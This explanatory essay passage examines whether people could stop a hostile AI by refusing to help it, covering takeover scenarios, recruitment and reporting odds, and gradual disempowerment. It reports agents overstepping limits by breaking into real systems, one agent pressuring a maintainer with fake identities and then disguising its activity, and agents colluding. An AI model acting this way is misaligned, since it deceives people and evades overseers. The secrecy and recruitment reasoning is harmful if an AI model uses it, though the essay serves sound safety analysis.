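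With that many copies, the AIs would not need people to do their thinking, but people could still switch off the computers the AIs run on. Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for human allies who would rent or buy property for them. The authorities might not notice anything wrong, because the property would officially belong to people. The AIs could recruit these allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge.

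Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs cooperate with each other. If some of them sided with people, the hostile ones would face opponents that thought as fast as they did and could warn their owners. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies or governments would not help if the AIs all had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. That is true, but whether they would work together is one of the main points in dispute.

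Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect an AI to find help. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An imprisoned boss can't carry out his own orders, and the guards know who he is, but people outside still do what he says.

Most of these bosses had built their organisations before they went to prison. Their men knew them, and often feared for their families if they disobeyed. But Brazil's largest gang, the PCC, began inside a São Paulo prison in 1993, and in 2006 its jailed leaders directed attacks on police across the state. Its founders recruited other prisoners face to face. An AI would have no fellow inmates who shared its grievances, but it could talk to far more people at once than a prisoner with a smuggled phone.

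Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after an AI produced the announcement. This is a good example of people helping unknowingly, but going to see a parade takes very little effort, so it doesn't show that the same people would have done anything harder.

Their boldest claim is that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If so, it would hardly matter if millions of other people refused. This claim also has little evidence behind it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, very few novices completed the core tasks with an AI's advice. Skilled assistants would do better, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence could design something that two people could make.

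### Doubts about recruiting on a large scale

James Fodor, who criticizes takeover scenarios including Karnofsky's, complains that the AI in them is often simply defined as good at manipulating people, with no explanation of how it got that way. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers largely through their personal presence and their victories, and Fodor doubts that an AI could inspire the same loyalty through text or video. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. It could also pay people, but governments can freeze bank accounts. If it took territory, it could face a blockade.

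Fodor also doubts that an AI could build new weapons quickly or secretly. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Projects like these need special equipment and expert staff, any of whom might ask what they are working on.

Fodor accepts that an AI might overcome all these obstacles. By 2026 AI models could out-argue champion debaters in writing, so short conversations no longer look like an obstacle. His other points are stronger, but they apply mainly to an AI that needs a mass movement, an army or an industry. The same is true of Elkus's objection that helpers are unreliable. An AI that needed only five people would not need Napoleon's talents, and it could replace any helper who let it down.

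In 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz ran Twitter polls to find out which parts of a takeover people doubt. He asked his followers to imagine a superintelligence loose on the internet that could copy itself and wanted to kill everyone. To keep the plan simple, he ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology. The AI would make money, pay people to do things and prevent rival superintelligences from existing. It would then gather power, avoid being shut down, put its own people in control and automate the infrastructure it needed before killing everyone.

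Few respondents doubted that people would work for the AI if it paid them. They were much more divided on the step about rivals, which 43.7% thought would probably work and 48.6% thought probably wouldn't. 34.1% thought the plan as a whole was likely to work, and 49.1% did not.

Mowshowitz's followers are not typical of the public, and he did not consider the experiment a complete success. About 30% of respondents expected each of the last five steps to fail, even though they were told to assume the earlier steps had worked. Some of them were probably rejecting the whole scenario instead of judging each step. Still, the poll suggests that people who doubt a takeover usually have reasons other than expecting everyone to turn down the AI's money.

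If one person refuses to help a hostile AI, it can often ask another, which can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If a plan has ten steps and each attempt at a step has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan will succeed about 11% of the time with one attempt per step, and about 66% of the time with two independent attempts. This assumes that a failed attempt does not give the plan away.

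Mowshowitz points out that modern societies look easy to attack, yet people rarely exploit their weaknesses, which counts somewhat against his own view. He suggests that most people don't want to, and that the rest lack the skill, fear retaliation or can't coordinate. A superintelligence would have less trouble with skill and coordination. But if societies are harder to attack than they look, that would be true for an AI as well.

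### How many helpers, and how many reports

Suppose an AI asks n strangers to help with something plainly wrong. Each agrees with probability a and reports the request with probability r, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one helper = 1 − (1 − a)^n

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − r)^n

Nobody knows the real values of a and r for a request like this. If 1% of people agree and 0.1% report it, the results are:

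| People asked | Expected helpers | Chance of at least one helper | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | about 1 in 22,000 |

An AI has a good chance of recruiting in secret if it needs one helper, but almost no chance if it needs a hundred. Suppose a fraction a of the people it asks agree to help and a fraction r report it. To get k helpers it has to ask about k/a people, so the chance that nobody reports it is roughly e^(−kr/a). With the numbers used here, r is about a tenth of a, so each extra helper reduces that chance by about a tenth.

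Nearly 99% of the people in this example refuse and do nothing else, which slows the AI a little. The one person in a thousand who reports it is a much greater danger to it. If reporting rose to 1%, the chance that none of 100 people reported the AI would fall from 90% to 37%. Refusal therefore protects people much better when those who refuse also report the AI.

In practice the chances would not be independent. One report might lead investigators to everyone the AI had contacted, so secrecy could be harder to keep than the table implies. Helpers can also change their minds. If each of ten helpers had a 1% chance per month of giving the plan away, the plan would have about a 30% chance of staying secret for a year. But a clever AI would look for people who were likely to agree and unlikely to talk, rather than ask at random. Many of those who reported it might also not be taken seriously,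 since the police get plenty of reports about strange messages.

People can't report a plot they don't know they are helping. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares an AI that hires people online to the leader of a gang in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan. Each worker might do a small job without realising that it was part of a crime. The plan could then stay secret even with a hundred helpers, if no single job looked suspicious and nobody connected the jobs.

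The law gives these workers little reason to ask questions. Krook explains that someone who unknowingly takes part in a crime may lack criminal intent, and an AI can't legally have any, so it can be unclear whether anyone is responsible. Krook would make both the people who use AI agents and the workers the agents hire strictly liable for commonly known risks, which means they could be responsible even if they intended no harm. Workers might then ask more questions, but they might not get honest answers, and strict liability seems harsh on someone who earned $25 for an errand.

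### Incidents in 2026

An AI can also do some harm without recruiting anyone. During a test of their abilities in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

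No person agreed to help with these break-ins, but people had given the agents hacking exercises, and in Anthropic's case someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The incidents show that refusal offers no protection at steps that don't require anyone's agreement. They are not evidence that the agents wanted to harm humanity, because the agents were trying to complete the exercises.

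The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case in which an AI agent needed a person's approval. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs agents did things on the live internet that went beyond the test, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real software project that anyone could contribute to. It used invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer recognised that the code was harmful and refused.

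Refusal worked in this case, which is better evidence than a survey of what people say they would do. But the maintainer had the power to stop the change, understood the code and took the time to read it. These conditions are becoming less common as companies automate code review.

When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited some of its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. An AI that can't persuade people may therefore get some help from other AIs.

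The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. It found no real-world harm. It still doesn't know whether the agent fully understood that it was dealing with real people. The models were also only as good as humans at this kind of work, or somewhat better, so a maintainer who stopped one of them might not stop a superintelligence.

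In Anthropic's tests, the newest of three Claude models refused to continue an attack once it decided that the target was real, though Help Net Security reports that it had already gone further than Anthropic would have liked. An older model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Another noticed the same thing, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

### Help that people give openly

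The chance that someone will report an AI matters only if the AI has something to hide. GPT-4o's users campaigned openly to keep it available, and people who make money from an AI could defend it openly too. Mowshowitz expects that even if everyone knew a superintelligence was gathering power, people would argue about whether it was dangerous, and some would have good commercial reasons to say it wasn't.

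Rulers also rely on open help from people, such as soldiers at a roadblock, who know whom they are working for and may refuse to continue. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to seize power. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, and commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm it. The coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argued in 2025 that people seizing power have often needed many others to cooperate, so refusal by soldiers and officials has been an important check. If AI systems and robots could do their work, a small group could take over with fewer people's help. The three writers are mainly concerned with humans who use AI to seize power, but an AI that wanted power for itself would benefit from the same change. A leader who replaced his soldiers with machines would also be vulnerable to whatever controlled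 them.

Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, and a coup may fail if only some of them refuse. If copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse in the same situation. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups and to check them for secret loyalties. This could make machines refuse more dependably than soldiers, who sometimes do fire on crowds. But it would give little protection against a hostile AI unless that AI was unable to control or replace the machines that refused.

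### Work that people hand over

An AI does not need to recruit anyone if people give it control for ordinary reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI tried to take over. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of America's national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

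People would have less leverage if AI did their work more cheaply. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less need to please its citizens, and a strike by people whose work no longer mattered would put no pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think firms that refused to adopt AI would lose to firms that adopted it. The successful firms could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might live comfortably for a long time while losing their say over what happened. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities.

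In this account, nobody receives a request that sounds worth refusing. A manager buys software that does the bookkeeping better, and an official lets a program handle applications because the queue is too long. Each of them may be right to do it. To refuse, people would need a rule that stopped everyone from making such choices, and they would have to adopt it while they still had enough power to enforce it.

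People can probably keep more after they stop working than the argument implies. Pensioners supply little labour, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway gets much of its income from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. These examples suggest that people should secure their rights before they lose their economic importance, but don't show that those rights would last if nobody's work were needed.

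*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is fair because progress could stall, or an early disaster could lead governments to intervene. It would then matter whether people could still switch the systems off.

*Takeover Not Required* argues that people probably couldn't stop a hostile AI by refusing to help it, because it would probably already be running important parts of the economy. People give the most work to whichever system performs best, the essay argues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the essay as one author's personal view. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

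The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that tries to understand every trade before approving it, while the other does whatever its AI recommends. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so it earns much more. The example depends on trades being quick and speed being valuable, so it fits a hospital or a water authority less well. A law requiring every firm to check its trades would remove much of the second firm's advantage, at least if other countries had the same law.

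Turning off the AI systems would require many people to agree at the same time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would be expensive and dangerous, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute if they wished. In its essay, MIRI predicts much fiercer opposition to shutting down AI, since some people would deny that the threat existed.

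People have accepted greater disruption than this when they were frightened enough. In spring 2020, governments across much of the world closed schools and businesses within weeks because of Covid-19. But they did it after people had begun to die, and opposition soon grew. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence could also argue against a shutdown. The essay is too pessimistic if it means that people can never coordinate a costly shutdown. It makes a better case that they would struggle to do so before the harm was obvious, which might be too late with a superintelligence.

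A shutdown also does more harm as people come to rely on AI. In one of the essay's examples, a hospital that saves 100 patients a week starts using AI and saves 200. If it later gives up the AI, another 100 patients a week will die. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o despite the protests because it had newer models to replace it. The hospital might have nothing to replace its AI with, especially if it had stopped training people to work without one.
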